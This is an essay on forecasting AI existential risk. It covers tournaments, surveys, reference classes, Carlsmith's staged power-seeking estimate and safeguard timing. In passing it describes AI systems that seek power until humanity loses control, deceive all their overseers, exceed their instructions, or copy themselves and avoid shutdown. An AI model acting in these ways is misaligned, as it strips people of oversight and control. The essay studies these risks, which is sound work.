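A forecast of when AI will reach a given level can eventually be judged early or late, but a forecast that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2100 can't be tested this way. Nobody would be left to score it if everyone died, and survival would be consistent with both a 5% forecast and a 0.1% forecast. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, thinks a 10% chance within a decade is not unreasonable, though he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

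Kahneman and Tversky's corrections require past outcomes, both to calculate the class average and to measure predictability (ρ). Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the next day's temperature, but people forecasting human extinction have no past cases to learn from.

Years that pass safely are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose one person puts the risk between 2023 and 2100 at 20%, another puts it at 0.12%, and both spread it evenly over the years. The first would give ten safe years a probability of 97.1%, and the second 99.98%. After ten safe years, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should lower their confidence in the first only from 50% to 49.3%.

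### The 2022 tournament

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about these risks. Hadshar notes that the organizers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions because these would take decades to resolve. Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting what others will predict. This encourages effort, but it also rewards participants for mistakes the group shares.

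*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the median estimates for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives those for all causes. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years.

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |
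| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was 25% of their median for catastrophe from AI, and the superforecasters' was 20%. Ratios of medians are rough, but these suggest that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

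Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

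In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages reduced estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. In a comment on the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it.

The organizers hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, none statistically significant. The experts predicted AI benchmark results more accurately, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's risk estimates. The test may also be weak, because predicting benchmark scores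 and judging whether humanity could survive a hostile AI probably require different knowledge.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited a change outside the project, the greater attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk.

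Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which they describe as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. This may explain disagreement among machine-learning researchers in general, but the skeptics in Rosenberg and Karger's study had spent a median of 80 hours on the project.

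The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

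The groups also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. This is far less feedback than anyone would need to estimate ρ.

### Reference classes for a catastrophe

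The concerned group started from what often happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Each starting point works like a reference class, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

The species displaced by humans are a selected group, because extinctions are more memorable than survival. Rats and pigeons, for example, have done well alongside people. Suppose a continent had 1,000 species of mammals and birds when humans arrived, and 50 died out, including 40 of its 50 large mammals. By this comparison, humanity's risk from AI is 80% if we are grouped with the large mammals and 5% if we are grouped with all the mammals and birds. The comparison also leaves out people's influence over how AI is designed, which other species did not have over humans.

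Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, are only weak evidence that the risk from advanced AI is low. None came close to causing extinction, but people give this name to technologies that turned out to be useful everywhere, so one that destroyed its users would probably not have been included. The class is also small, and 20 technologies that each carry a 14% risk can all prove harmless. It would take about 2,500 harmless ones to rule out a risk above the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%. The skeptics therefore need other arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

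No prediction of human extinction has come true, but this is not evidence that the risk is close to zero, because nobody would be alive to record it if one had. Predictions of smaller disasters are more informative, but some failed because people acted on them. In the 1970s, chemists warned that certain gases would destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase the gases out. A list of failed predictions could include this warning, although the chemists were right about the danger.

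Hazardous industries have observed accident rates. If each nuclear plant has a one in 5,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, an industry with 400 plants will average one every 12.5 years. By analogy, serious AI accidents are likely even if each system is fairly safe. However, investigators can study industrial accidents and improve the rules, so the accident rate of a mature industry reflects lessons from earlier disasters. We cannot use these rates to estimate the chance of a first accident from which nobody recovers.

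An average of the four classes would depend heavily on their weights. Giving the large mammals a weight of only 10% adds eight percentage points to the forecast, many times the skeptics' estimate.

### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey.

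The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. If 2% of respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. Only a tenth of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

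Estimates vary at least as much with who answers as with when. The audience for a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% to a similar question before the event. In a Nordic poll of 50 researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80%, while others called it low or said too little was known for an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that AI accounted for about three percentage points of an estimated 5% risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the forecasting site Metaculus. Published estimates by well-known individuals are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many name no date, and that "doom" can mean anything from extinction to a permanent loss of power.

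The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel avoided some of these problems by specifying the event, the date and the speed of AI progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
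| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In these forecasts, the risk estimate depends on the AI timeline, so an error in the timeline causes an error in the estimate. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, an expert who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise his risk estimate for 2100 from 3.6% to 6.8%.

A larger survey used a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" outcomes, which included harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. According to MIT Sloan, the experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are.

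If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The estimates from the institute's panel imply a much lower chance, about 16% by 2031. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. The two surveys defined harm differently, and the 18 risks surely overlap, but support theory would also predict the gap, because the larger survey listed the parts of the risk separately.

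### Many steps to disaster, many steps to safety

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible mishaps will occur. For the same reason, people overestimate the chance that every step in a long story will happen. If an AI catastrophe requires a long chain of events, a vivid account of it will seem more likely than it is. If safety requires every safeguard to hold, a plan may still be likely to fail even when each part looks sound.

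Suppose five independent safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing. If any single failure leads to disaster, the risk is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If disaster requires all five to fail, the risk is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The argument therefore supports neither side until somebody shows which combinations of failures would lead to disaster. Backup safeguards are also less reassuring than the second figure suggests, because a single cause, such as an AI system that deceives all its overseers, could defeat all five. Adding a 5% chance of this raises the risk from 0.03% to just over 5%.

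The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known staged estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report that considers the period up to 2070. He gave each stage a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had occurred:

1. Building AI systems that can plan strategically and act on their plans becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
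3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that Carlsmith's final estimate was over 10%, and that reviewers who used the same stages reached different results. These differences are unsurprising, because small changes to each probability compound when multiplied. Lowering all six by 10 percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising them by 10 points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%.

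Critics object that multiplying stages can make almost anything look improbable. One reason is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened, and to revise their other beliefs accordingly. Suppose controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal chances. If it is hard, each of six stages toward disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Judged separately, each stage has a 60% chance, and multiplying the six gives 4.7%. But the correct answer is

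(0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 27%

The first stage has a 60% chance of happening. If it happens, control is probably hard, so the second stage has a 75% chance, and the chance rises to almost 90% by the sixth. Someone who assigns 60% to every stage understates the risk by a factor of nearly six.

A staged estimate can also be too low because it omits other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's estimate covers AI systems that seek power but not, for instance, people who use AI to make weapons. Cautious forecasters also avoid extreme probabilities, which can make the product of the stages' probabilities too high. If one stage has a 1% chance and the forecaster gives it 20%, the final estimate will be 20 times too high.

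In the 2023 project, the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. The skeptics' distrust is reasonable as a general rule, but a very low estimate of the risk also depends on assumptions that could fail together, for example, that society will notice the danger in time and that it will respond well.

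### Safeguards that arrive late

People who plan AI safety work may also commit the planning fallacy. OpenAI, for example, disbanded the team for its four-year alignment effort within the first year. Delays in this work matter most if advanced AI arrives earlier than expected.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer expects dangerous AI in ten years and the necessary safeguards in eight. Suppose also that each year of running such AI without the safeguards carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that the risk is zero once they are ready.

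| What happens | Safeguards ready | AI arrives | Years without safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts are right | Year 8 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Safeguards take 50% longer | Year 12 | Year 10 | 2 | 10% |
| AI arrives three years early | Year 8 | Year 7 | 1 | 5% |
| Both errors occur | Year 12 | Year 7 | 5 | 23% |
| Both take 50% longer | Year 12 | Year 15 | 0 | 0% |

The two errors together are worse than the sum of their separate effects, because the two-year margin is long enough to cover only one of them. The last row shows that the planning fallacy does no harm here if AI and safeguards are late by the same proportion. But there is more reason to expect delays in safety work, which people forecast from their own plans, than in AI, which has recently tended to reach benchmarks sooner than forecast. The institute's 2026 panelists, both optimists and pessimists, agreed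 that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

AI may speed up safety research as well as its own development, which could help safeguards be ready before the systems that need them. Companies or governments could also delay a system until its safeguards are ready, in which case slow safety work would make the product late instead of causing a catastrophe. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

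Even with unbiased forecasts, advanced AI could arrive before the safeguards are ready. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of four years for the AI date and three years for the safeguards date, the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or five years. A planned margin of two years then leaves a 34% chance that AI arrives first.

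The right margin depends on what each error costs. Safeguards that are ready too early waste some money, and researchers may have designed them for the wrong kind of system. Safeguards that are ready too late may allow harm that nobody can undo. If each year late costs nine times as much as each year early, the planner should aim for a chance of being ready in time of

9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%

This requires a margin of 6.4 years, so the target should be year 3.6 instead of year 8. Waiting for safeguards also postpones whatever benefits AI would bring. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how large a risk of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

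### What recorded incidents can supply

Small AI failures are common enough to have measurable rates. Records can show how often a system exceeds its instructions, how often a safeguard stops it, and how long people take to notice. Some of these figures could replace guesses in a staged estimate. Calculating the rates requires counting uses as well as failures. If reported incidents triple while use grows fivefold, the rate per use has fallen by 40%, although someone who saw only a list of incidents might conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous.

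Extrapolating from small failures to large ones is much less reliable. Suppose 1,000 incidents have each cost at least $1 million, and that losses follow a power law like the one for IT overruns. The expected number of incidents costing more than $100 billion is then 0.01 if the exponent is 1, but about three if it is 0.5. Very large losses are too rare to show which exponent is right. Extinction may not follow the same power law, because most accidents end when somebody notices and intervenes, while the feared catastrophe involves a system that people cannot stop.

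Theory generally did not persuade the skeptics in the 2023 project, but they said they would revise their estimates if AI showed dangerous capabilities in the real world. The concerned group would worry less if years of further progress produced no AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.
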